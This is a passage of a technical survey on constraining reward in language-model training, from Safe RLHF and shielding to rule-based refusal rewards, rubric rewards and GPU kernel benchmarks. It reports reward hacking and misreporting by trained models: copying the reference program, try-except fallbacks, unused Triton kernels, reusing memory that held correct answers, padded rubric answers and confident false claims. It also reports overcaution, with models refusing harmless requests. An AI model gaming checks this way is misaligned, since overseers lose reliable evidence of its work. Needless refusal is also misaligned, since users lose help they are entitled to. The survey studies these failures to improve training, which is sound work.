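Dai and colleagues initially aimed for a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They replaced this goal with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about all possible responses. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives much the same reason for the change.

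The change weakens the limit more than it may appear to, because the limit applies to the average score rather than the rate of violations. In the second and third rounds of training, the limit was an average cost of −3. A model would meet it if 80% of its responses scored −5 and 20% scored +5. Very safe answers to harmless questions can therefore offset harmful answers elsewhere.

Training began with Alpaca-7B, a small model derived from Meta's first LLaMA. Three rounds reduced the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human annotators. The model's Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses in human comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, raters would prefer the final model to Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

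The results can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because the researchers also collected new prompts by attacking the latest model before the second and third rounds, and trained new reward and cost models in each round. The first round provides a cleaner test, since they compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged their results worse than the multiplier's.

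For an auditor, the 2.45% is more useful than knowing that training used a limit. The cost models classified responses correctly 96% of the time in the first round but only about 85% in the later two, so a low average cost is uncertain evidence of safety. The human labels behind the 2.45% came from outside the reward loop, but they cover only one set of prompts and single-turn conversations with a 2023 model, and are now mainly of historical interest.

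### Later versions for language models

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the Safe RLHF objective as standard but caps the multiplier. A cap keeps the penalty from growing without bound but can leave the limit unmet. In the example with policies A and B, a cap of 10 would leave the model on policy A, with violations in 30% of episodes, no matter how long training continued.

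Several successors change the kind of guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the training procedure to meet the safety limit with at least a chosen probability. This is closer to what an auditor needs because it accounts for the uncertainty in estimating average cost from a limited sample. RAD, a 2026 method, constrains the distribution of costs as well as the average, which should make it harder for very safe answers to offset harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which describes RAD, leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text, so anyone who runs the weights without that step loses the protection.

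*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that also take images. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* criticises Safe RLHF for the memory and computation needed to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty, so researchers have not agreed that the multiplier is worth using.

*RLVP* (2026) penalizes methods rather than the content of answers. For an agent that operates a phone, exact rules penalize each offending action, such as acting without proper authentication, while the reward for the outcome stays in place. The paper warns that a badly designed penalty can teach the agent to do nothing, much as the four-legged robot in Safety Gym ended up earning almost no reward.

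### A cap on learned reward hacking

These methods need someone to define the cost. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to extract it from a model that has already learned to hack. They collect responses to the same prompts from the model before and after RLHF, then train a new reward network to pick out one post-RLHF response mixed in with four pre-RLHF responses. A network that can do this has learned an approximation of what RLHF rewarded.

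The researchers next split the network's score into many small features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into parts that people can interpret. They take a set of known hacks, typically 100 to 500 examples, and look for features whose contribution to the reward on those examples is at least two standard deviations above usual. The sum of these contributions is the hacking component of the reward, and the rest is the clean component.

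One of their four remedies trains the model to maximise the clean component while keeping the average hacking component below a ceiling, usually 10% to 20% of its original value. A multiplier enforces the ceiling, as described above. Another remedy subtracts the hacking component multiplied by a fixed weight.

| Measure | Original training | Fixed penalty | Cap with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
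| Gap between training reward and true reward | 1.86 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Share of responses both longer and worse than alternatives | 42% | 16% | 15% |
| Harmless requests refused | 23.4% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| Harmful requests refused | 89.8% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

Both remedies worked well, and the differences between them are too small to favour either. This result is less encouraging for the multiplier than the one in Safe RLHF. The multiplier's remaining advantage is that the designer doesn't have to tune the weight, although she does have to choose a ceiling.

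Beigi and colleagues describe the cap as a guarantee that hacking stays below the ceiling once training has converged. However, the cap applies to the average of a learned score, which ranks a hacked response above a legitimate one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of hack. The researchers also acknowledge that their need for labelled examples limits the method on hacks nobody has anticipated. Although the cap uses learned features, it can miss a new kind of hack, just as a list of forbidden methods can. If the hack relied on features outside the hacking component, the model would earn clean reward for it.

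### Blocking an action before it happens

A limit on average harm still permits harmful actions at individual steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed preventing them with a shield, a program that checks actions before they reach the environment. In one version, the shield lists the safe actions at each step and the agent chooses among them. In the other, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces unsafe choices. Action masking, a common way to implement the list, sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero before the agent chooses.

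The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A rule might require that a valve, once opened, stays open for at least three seconds. The designer also needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, because an action that breaks no rule now can make a later violation unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before the edge. The shield therefore has to rule out every state from which the environment could force a violation. To find these states, the algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves.

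A shield uses a model of the environment to turn a forbidden outcome into a list of permitted actions at each step. If the model is right, the rule against that outcome holds at every step, during training and afterwards, however badly the agent has learned. The model can be coarse, but it has to allow for everything the real environment might do. For example, a shield computed for dry roads provides no guarantee on ice. A more cautious model is safer but blocks more actions that would have been fine, so the agent learns somewhat less.

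When outcomes are random, there may be no perfectly safe action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a grid world with slippery ground next to lava. Before training starts, its software generates a model of the grid and calculates the risk of ending in the lava. It then applies shields with different risk thresholds through action masking. The auditor's claim is again about probability, but it is calculated from the model instead of estimated from a sample of rollouts.

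Experiments support the guarantee while the shield is in place. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), only shielded agents never violated the specification. The researchers also removed the shield partway through training, and agents that lost it gradually performed about as well as those that kept it. This is mildly reassuring about what an agent learns while a shield blocks some of its actions, but good performance doesn't show that the agent never violates the specification.

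Language-model agents can work under similar rules if the designer restricts what they can do. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) describes an agent as a fixed set of states with a limited choice of moves. The language model proposes a move. If the move breaks a rule, such as a ban on using test data during training, the program rejects it and prompts the model again.

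A coding agent with access to a command line is much harder to shield. To prevent test tampering, the shield would have to predict whether each command could change the tests. Running a program that the model has just written might change them, so a cautious shield would have to block every such program, which would make most programming tasks impossible. Keeping the tests on a separate machine that the agent can't reach removes the need for this prediction, but it protects only the files that the designer thought to move.

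## OpenAI's rule-based rewards for refusals

When someone asks a chatbot for malware, the text of the reply matters most, and a designer can describe fairly exactly what a good refusal contains. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) turned such descriptions into a reward. The researchers worked at OpenAI, which had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, according to the company's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The method mixes required and forbidden features, and later methods still do so in much the same way.

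The researchers wanted to rely less on human annotators because instructions for annotators are hard to write and slow to correct. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. More seriously, the first model the team trained on human safety data refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the data included an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team had to add such examples by hand to get a usable baseline.

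### From a policy to a score

The policy in the experiments assigns each request one of three response types. Requests for criminal advice, hate speech or illegal sexual content call for a hard refusal, which is short and firm. Users who say they want to harm themselves, or who ask how to do it, should get a soft refusal, which is more sympathetic. The model should comply with harmless requests and with borderline ones, such as a request to classify a hateful text. Mu and colleagues broke the policy into 21 yes-or-no propositions about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". Computing the reward then takes four steps.

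1. A grader model reads the request and the response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
2. A program multiplies the relevant probabilities to get a score for each of five classes, from "ideal" to "contains disallowed content", and rescales the scores to add up to 1.
3. A linear model multiplies each of these probabilities by a weight and adds up the results.
4. Training adds this sum to the score from an ordinary reward model, which learned only from human rankings of helpfulness.

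In symbols, with φᵢ for the probabilities and wᵢ for the weights:

total reward = helpfulness score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For prompts that call for a hard refusal, these were one ideal response, two flawed refusals and one response with the disallowed content. The policy already implies their order, so nobody had to rank them. The researchers then adjusted the weights with the aim of giving the better response in each pair a total reward at least 1 higher than the worse one. They did this by minimising the average of max(0, 1 + reward of the worse − reward of the better), which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

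The researchers labelled only 518 responses themselves, to tune the grader's instructions. On those responses, the largest grader judged about 94% of propositions correctly, compared with 44% for the smallest.

### One refusal worked through

Suppose a user asks for malware, and the model produces three separate responses: a brief refusal, a refusal that scolds the user, and working malware. For the brief refusal, the grader might give probabilities of 98% that it apologises, 99% that it says the model cannot help, 95% that it adds nothing else and 97% that it avoids judging the user. These multiply to about 0.89, and rescaling might bring the probability of the ideal class to 90%.

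We can use weights that Mu and colleagues chose by hand in a side experiment. An ideal response gets 1, an acceptable one with stylistic flaws gets 1/3, an unacceptable or illogical one gets −1/3, and one with disallowed content gets −1. The helpfulness scores and class probabilities below are invented.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Class probabilities | Rule score | Total | Total with weights × 4 |
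|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.5 | 90% ideal, 10% acceptable | 0.93 | 1.43 | 4.23 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.8 | 10% ideal, 90% unacceptable | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Working malware | 3.0 | 100% disallowed | −1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

With the original weights, the malware response gets the highest reward because its helpfulness score outweighs the rule. Multiplying the weights by 4 is just enough to rank all three responses correctly, with gaps of at least 1 between their rewards. The real procedure sets each weight separately and has to work for thousands of prompts at once.

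Mu and colleagues tested the hand-set weights at their original values and at ten times those values. Both versions made the model refuse more harmless requests than the fitted weights did. With the larger weights, the model was about as safe as one trained on human safety data and refused far fewer harmless requests.

### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

The main experiment compared three models of about GPT-4's size. One learned only from helpfulness data, one also learned from human safety data, and one also learned from the rules. Members of the research team labelled the responses without knowing which model had written them.

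| Training | Unsafe responses | Needless refusals | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 0.0% | 15.3% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so it weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally. The model with no safety training scores higher on it than the model that gave no unsafe answers. A developer who thinks a bomb recipe is much worse than an unanswered question would rank the models differently.

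The human evaluation also contained only 70 requests that called for a hard refusal. On 790 real user prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled 14.3% of the helpfulness-only model's answers unsafe, compared with 4.8% for the model trained with the rules and 1.2% for the model trained on human data.

The rules had little effect on general ability, as scores on four standard benchmarks stayed within 1.5 points of the helpfulness-only model's. Part of the gain in safety came from an earlier step, in which the researchers trained the model to imitate the ideal responses written for fitting the weights. In a test on smaller models, this imitation training made the model moderately safer even without the rules. Using the rules without it led to more needless refusals than using both.

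### A prescribed form with forbidden features

For a hard refusal, the rules require an apology and a statement of inability, and they forbid judgmental, threatening or insulting language. They also forbid adding anything to the brief refusal. This last rule is almost a list of permitted methods with a single entry, because it counts against any extra content, including kinds that the policy's writers never considered. Preventing the model from learning other ways to refuse does almost no harm, because users have little need for original refusals.

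The rules for harmless requests work more like a forbidden list. They require a complete answer and prohibit a few faults, such as claiming to have human feelings. The ordinary reward model scores everything else. A designer would struggle to write a permitted list for these requests, because good answers to them have no common form.

Both kinds of rule depend on classifying the request correctly. For example, the rules require a soft refusal to encourage the user to seek professional help, but count that encouragement as a fault in a hard refusal. The automatic labels used in training agreed with human labels on 85% of the requests they marked for compliance, 90% of those marked for a hard refusal and 96% of those marked for a soft refusal.

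In more recent work, "rule-based reward" often means something else. DeepSeek used the term for R1-Zero's automatic checks of answer and format, which don't need a language model as a grader and contain no policy on what a response should say.

### Rubrics and the faults they leave out

Rubric rewards extend graded propositions to tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. Each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, and a grader model decides which ones a response meets. The usual formula, given in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), adds the weights of the desired features a response has and the undesired features it avoids, then divides the total by the sum of all the weights.

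For example, a rubric might give 5 points for naming a danger sign, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor, and 4 for not recommending a dose without asking the patient's age. A response that misses only the advice to visit a doctor scores 9/12, or 0.75. An empty response scores 4/12, because it recommends no dose. A rubric made up only of prohibitions would give the empty response full marks, so a rubric needs some requirements to make the model answer.

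Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria the grader had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by three frontier models. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training with the weaker grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

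Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Its gains were mostly on criteria that require something to be present. A list of required features is therefore a poor substitute for a list of permitted ones. A response can include every required feature along with any number of errors, unless another criterion rules them out, as OpenAI's ban on additional content did for refusals.

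An incomplete rubric can reward dishonesty. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by language models, using questions that the available evidence can't settle. An honest response has to admit this. In one example, a response that falsely gave a definite probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than the honest one.

Designers can add prohibitions once they know how a model games the rubric. The technical report for Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, describes rubrics meant to eliminate reward hacking. The report calls them "prescriptive", but they mainly forbid things. A response must not open by praising the user or the question, or explain why it is a good response. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident answers even to ambiguous questions, partly because they discourage hedging.

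Another remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random subset of criteria at every training step so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Repair seems better suited to missing criteria, since dropping existing criteria can't add the missing ones.

### Forbidden words against useful answers

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) compare the two approaches more directly in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*. They study unlearning, which tries to make a trained model stop revealing certain knowledge, in this case facts about ten famous people, including Bruce Lee and Karl Marx. When asked about Bruce Lee's martial art, for instance, the model should say something useful about martial arts in general without revealing facts about him.

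The simplest reward gave 1 if the response contained no words or phrases from a forbidden list, and 0 otherwise. The second kept the list but gave more for responses that a classifier didn't recognise as refusals. The third used a rubric that gave nothing for a refusal or a leak, and full marks only for a useful answer on the broader topic. The researchers used GRPO to train models of four sizes with each reward, and a separate AI judge then checked the models' responses to new questions. The table gives medians across the ten people for the smallest and largest models, which have 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

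| Reward | Useful broad answers, small | Leaks, small | Useful broad answers, large | Leaks, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words | 6% | 3% | 96% | 50% |
| Forbidden words, refusals discouraged | 91% | 58% | 98% | 37% |
| Rubric | 98% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

The small model satisfied the list of forbidden words by avoiding the question. The large one usually gave a useful answer but still revealed facts about the person in half its responses, which was possible because a word list can miss paraphrases and aliases. Discouraging refusals made the small model more useful, but also made it reveal much more about the person. It also led some models to recite boilerplate about AI policy, which the classifier didn't count as refusing.

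The rubric did much better than the word list, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of prescription. The rubric also forbids leaks and refusals, and its judge can detect a leak in any wording, whereas the word list only matches text. Part of the rubric's advantage may therefore come from better detection. The final check also measured something close to what the rubric had rewarded, and the researchers ran only one random seed for each person and setting.

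The rubric also depended on an earlier stage of training, in which all the models in the table learned to imitate examples of broad answers. Without that stage, training with the rubric started to work for only five of the ten people with the smallest model and for none with the largest. The untrained models almost always answered with facts about the person, so there were too few broad answers for GRPO to reinforce. A designer who prescribes an unusual kind of answer may first have to train the model on examples of it.

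### Rewarding good traits

In June 2026, OpenAI tested a much broader kind of prescription in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in realistic conversations, each with its own criteria for what a good response should do and avoid. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

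The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including evaluations of reward hacking, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The change was statistically significant for 30 of the improvements and three of the declines. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness, and it showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, so the gains came from what the criteria rewarded and not from the conversations alone.

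The trait-trained model also refused more often. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. The extra refusals don't explain most of the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

The experiment is encouraging for prescribing broad traits, but it had no arm that only penalised bad ones, so it can't show whether prescribing good behaviour works better than forbidding its opposite. OpenAI also ran the study on its own models and partly on its own internal evaluations, so outside researchers would struggle to repeat it.

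### What the output reveals about the method

For refusals, the distinction between output and method hardly matters. A reply that contains no malware is equally harmless however the model arrived at it. An auditor can estimate the rate of unsafe replies from a sample without knowing how the model produced them.

This changes when the reply reports on other work. A criterion such as "explains how the result was checked" rewards a sentence about checking, which the model can write without having checked anything. The model may sometimes get credit without writing that sentence. In about 35% of the wrongly credited cases that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, the grader had accepted something the response never stated.

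Correct outputs can also come from the wrong strategy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and no one could have detected the difference from its training scores.

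OpenAI's work on traits is the best evidence that rules about output can change the methods a model uses. In one version, the researchers rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health. On a set of impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, the score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. That score is probably the share of attempts without a hack, in which case the model still cheated in 60% of them. An auditor couldn't rely on this training to establish how any particular program passed its tests.

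Graders can use a rubric to judge the method only if they see the work itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes one approach, SRaR, which ties rubric items to individual steps of a mathematical argument.

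## GPU kernel training, where banned functions gave way to required execution

Running a program can reveal which parts of it perform the computation, which a grader may miss if it only reads the code. Between July 2025 and February 2026, researchers who train models to write code for graphics processors (GPUs) came to rely on this, moving from rules that banned certain functions by name to rules that required new code to actually run.

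A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. Most machine-learning code uses PyTorch, a Python library whose operations, such as matrix multiplication, call kernels that engineers have tuned. PyTorch normally runs these operations one at a time and writes each intermediate result to memory. A custom kernel can combine several operations, which avoids much of this memory use and can save a lot of time. Programmers write custom kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU programming, or in Triton, a simpler language that resembles Python.

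The usual benchmark, KernelBench, has 100 tasks with a single operation (level 1), 100 with a short sequence of operations (level 2) and 50 with a complete neural network (level 3). In each task, the model receives a PyTorch program and has to replace its operations with faster custom code. The grader checks that the two programs' outputs match on random inputs, then times both programs. A speedup of 2x means the new program takes half as long as the original.

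The original program passes these tests, so a model can get credit for a correct answer by returning it unchanged.

### Banning PyTorch by name

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) trained a model to write CUDA kernels. A correct answer earns 0.3 plus its speedup over the original program, and an incorrect one earns nothing. A copy of the original runs at 1x and earns 1.3. A genuine, correct kernel that runs at half the original speed earns 0.8, so a model that is still learning earns more by copying.

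Small models quickly found ways to avoid writing a working kernel. Some copied the PyTorch program outright. Others put a broken kernel inside a try-except statement, which fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed, or defined an empty class that inherited everything from the original. The researchers responded to these tricks by giving zero reward to any answer that contained torch.nn or torch.nn.functional (the parts of PyTorch that hold neural-network operations), "try", "except" or "pass". They also switched to a stronger model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, because copies get reinforced most when a model can't produce any working kernels itself.

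The stronger model used a subtler shortcut on level-2 tasks. It wrote kernels for operations that needed little compute and left the compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then gave zero reward to any answer containing PyTorch functional operators.

A word search is a crude detector. If it matches plain text, a program loses its whole reward for a comment that mentions a "forward pass". It can also miss PyTorch's matrix multiplication, which can be written as torch.matmul or with the @ sign, neither of which contains "torch.nn". A separate check that the solution used only CUDA may have caught these cases.

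In one exploit, the new program reused memory that still held the correct answer because the benchmark had just run the original program. The researchers removed this exploit by running the new program first, so they did not need a ban.

They trained on 180 tasks and tested on 100 others, giving the model 16 series of eight attempts at each task, with feedback after every attempt. The share of tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%. The mean speedup of the best kernel, counting unsolved tasks as zero, rose from 0.53x to 1.10x. The model could therefore still learn a lot from outcomes under the ban, but we don't know how much the ban limited its gains, because QwQ-32B wasn't also trained without it.

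It is less clear whether the ban worked. In *StitchCUDA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the finished Kevin model and found that one of its answers was the original program with a new comment. They then told the model not to copy PyTorch or hard-code outputs and gave it 15 rounds on each of 50 tasks. CUDA experts found at least one cheating answer on 22 tasks, and only cheating answers on four.

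Li and colleagues blame the word search, which they think was too loose. But the copied program uses torch.nn, which the search should have caught. The reward may also be partly responsible, since a detected copy earned zero, no less than an honest failure.

### From a required marker to a required launch

*AutoTriton* (2025) required Triton code instead of banning particular PyTorch functions. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it passed both the tests and a rule-based check that it was Triton code, and 0 otherwise. The check was meant to stop the model from submitting plain PyTorch.

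*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check gave zero to code without "@triton.jit", the marker that tells Triton to compile a function as a kernel. A program could pass by defining a marked kernel and never calling it, while PyTorch did all the computation. Liu and colleagues audited the released AutoTriton model and found that about 10% of its level-1 answers still involved this kind of hacking.

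They built an environment, KernelGym, that checks execution instead. It hooks into the code that Triton uses to launch kernels and records each launch. It runs every program in PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, and marks a program as incorrect if it launches no Triton kernel in either mode. The researchers tested both modes because one program contained an unused kernel and skipped the real computation in training mode, which made it look very fast.

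Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the check, and applied the check to both versions during evaluation. The share of answers that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising for the model trained with the check, but stopped improving after about 50 steps for the one trained without it. A stricter rule about method thus improved the outcome here, probably because training no longer rewarded unused kernels alongside real ones. In a larger model trained with the check, the hacking rate on level 2 fell from about 20% to about 3%.

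An auditor can now say that every accepted program launched at least one Triton kernel during testing. This is better evidence than a word search because it comes from a record of what ran, but it depends on the program under test being unable to alter that record. A program that runs in the same process as the recorder could in principle alter it, much as the models trained on LeetCode problems replaced the function that ran their tests.

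### One kernel is enough

A rule that requires one kernel encourages a model to write only one. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization. In their example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation and left everything else in PyTorch. That kernel used 0.014% of the program's GPU time, so speeding it up could save almost nothing. In a properly fused solution, the model's kernels accounted for 86.15% of GPU time.

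The usual speed measure, Fast@1, is the share of answers that are correct and at least as fast as the original. It can obscure the problem because a program that optimizes very little still counts. Fast@1.2 requires a speedup of at least 1.2x. During training, Fast@1 rose steadily while Fast@1.2 levelled off after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training, but correcting the instability didn't raise the Fast@1.2 plateau.

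They then changed the reward. The original version gave a correct program 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3. The new version adds the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels:

reward = 1 + speedup + (time in the model's kernels ÷ total GPU time)

An incorrect program still receives zero reward. The table pairs the two measured shares with invented speedups and adds an invented program that replaces every operation with slow code.

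| Program | Speedup | Share of GPU time | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 1.01x | 0.014% | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Fused | 1.30x | 86.15% | 2.30 | 3.16 |
| Everything replaced, slowly | 0.50x | 100% | 1.50 | 2.50 |

The original reward already favoured the fused program, but only by 0.29, and fusing operations is more likely to fail. If the lazy program works in 90% of attempts, its average reward is 1.81. To match that, the fused program has to work in 79% of attempts under the original reward, but only 57% under the new one.

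One side effect, shown in the last row of the table, is that a program taking twice as long as the original earns more than one that is slightly faster. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term is large enough to stop the model from raising its share with inefficient code. This is true when the model slows down a kernel it has already written, because the lost speedup always outweighs the gain in share, but not when it replaces a fast PyTorch operation with slower code of its own.

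The researchers also filtered the training data by the share of GPU time spent in the model's kernels. They dropped every answer below 30%, kept every answer above 40%, and kept those in between with a probability that rose with the share. A program that barely used its kernels would therefore be excluded from the training update.

Together, the new reward and the filter substantially raised Fast@1.2. Over all of reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on level 2 rose from 5.6% to 20.0%, compared with 9.2% for AutoTriton. A 14-billion-parameter version reached 25.6%, close to the 26.7% of Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

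These gains look smaller when compared with those from PyTorch's own compiler, which fuses operations automatically. When Liu and colleagues compared the models' programs with compiled versions of the original programs, only 0.8% of the smaller model's level-2 answers and 1.9% of the larger model's were at least 1.2 times as fast. An existing tool could therefore already do most of what the models had learned to do on these tasks.

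### Judges and rubrics

A launch record doesn't show whether a kernel does anything useful. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a Triton kernel only copies data while PyTorch performs the matrix multiplication. KernelGym's check would accept this program because a kernel runs.

Woo and colleagues used a language model as a judge to catch such cases. A rule-based check first confirms that the program calls its Triton kernels and flags any use of PyTorch modules. The judge, a model such as Qwen3-235B, then assesses whether the code really implements the task. An answer that fails either check receives no reward for correctness or speed. Liu and colleagues criticise this judge as imprecise compared with a record of execution, but the judge and the execution record catch different problems, and a designer could use both.

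The stricter verifier greatly changed the apparent success of existing models. The table shows the share of tasks that each model answered correctly at least once in ten tries.

| Model | Level 1, ordinary check | Level 1, strict check | Level 2, ordinary check | Level 2, strict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 70% | 50% | 76% | 0% |
| TritonRL | 58% | 56% | 42% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 64% | 53% | 60% | 12% |

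The strict check that reduced AutoTriton's level-2 score from 76% to 0% rejects fakes, but it also rejects programs that use Triton for part of the task and PyTorch for the rest, so the 0% does not mean that every answer was fake. Liu and colleagues, who accept such mixed programs, found that 30.6% of AutoTriton's level-2 answers were correct and at least as fast as the original. The tests differed in other ways too, but a model's success rate depends heavily on which methods the evaluator accepts.

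The strict rule also gave the model little to learn from on harder tasks. TritonRL solved 6% of level-2 tasks before reinforcement learning and 7% after training on level-1 tasks. When trained on level-2 tasks instead, it stayed at 6%. Woo and colleagues think valid answers may have been too rare to provide much reward.

StitchCUDA takes a more lenient approach to lazy programs. Li and colleagues had found in early experiments that giving them zero made rewards too scarce, and they point out that a lazy program does at least contain a real kernel. Their system gives zero only to incorrect answers and to major cheating, such as plain PyTorch or hard-coded outputs. All other answers earn:

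reward = (speedup + 0.3) × (1 + rubric score), up to a maximum of 5

A language model grades each program from 1 to 5 on four qualities: avoiding hacks, using advanced CUDA techniques, covering many operations, and following instructions. The combined score runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so a top-rated program receives three times the reward of a bottom-rated one of the same speed. During training, the researchers used Qwen3-32B as the grader, the same model they were training to write the code.

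Li and colleagues compared this reward with one based only on correctness and speed. With the rubric, the model solved nine of ten level-3 tasks at a mean speedup of 1.50x, compared with five at 0.46x without it. Experts found cheating in at least one round on 8 of 50 tasks with the rubric, 16 without it, and 10 before any reinforcement learning. The difference between 8 and 10 is too small to mean much, but rewarding only correctness and speed seems to have encouraged cheating. The experiment does not separate the effects of forbidding hacks and rewarding good technique.

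### Is "only inline CUDA" a ban or a permitted list?

Kevin's grader checked that a solution used only inline CUDA, which is CUDA code embedded in a Python program. That rule is a permitted list with one entry, but the word searches that Baronio and colleagues describe use a forbidden list. An auditor can therefore conclude from a passed search only that the banned words were absent.

The single permitted entry fixes the language but leaves the algorithm open, which helps to explain why Kevin could still learn so much. On one task, Kevin's first kernel ran at 1.06x. Over the next six attempts, it tried different loop orders, one of which slowed the program to 0.61x. It then reached 1.93x by making the size of the convolution a constant so that the compiler could unroll the loops, a technique that nobody had to list as permitted.

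The rules differ most on programs that mix custom code with PyTorch. The table applies each rule as its designers state it, assuming a perfect detector.

| Program | Kevin | AutoTriton | KernelGym | TritonRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Unused kernel, PyTorch does the work | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Kernel that only copies data, PyTorch does the work | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
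| Real kernel for a trivial step, PyTorch does the rest | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Fused kernels, with the convolution left to PyTorch | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The program in the last row is often a good one. PyTorch passes convolutions to cuDNN, a library that Nvidia has tuned heavily for its own hardware, and Liu and colleagues' fused example leaves its convolution to cuDNN. During training, their model tried writing convolutions in Triton but couldn't match cuDNN, so it concentrated on fusing the other operations. Kevin's rule would give this program no reward.

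StitchCUDA's showcase solution is an even clearer case. It speeds up part of a language model by calling cuBLASLt, another Nvidia library, which can fuse a matrix multiplication with the steps that follow it, and it uses PyTorch for the attention layers. The printed code contains no handwritten kernel, although the coding model's prompt requires one. StitchCUDA's rubric lists cuBLASLt among the advanced techniques that deserve credit, so the system rewarded a good method that its prompt ruled out.

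Even plain PyTorch can be the right answer. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix. The original program builds the full diagonal matrix, which is almost entirely zeros, before multiplying. CUDA-L1, another model trained to write kernels, instead used PyTorch to multiply each row by the matching diagonal entry, for a reported speedup of 64.4x. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this reduces the number of multiplications from 69 billion to about 17 million. Li and colleagues count the answer as reward hacking because it contains no CUDA, although it would satisfy a user who wanted a faster program.

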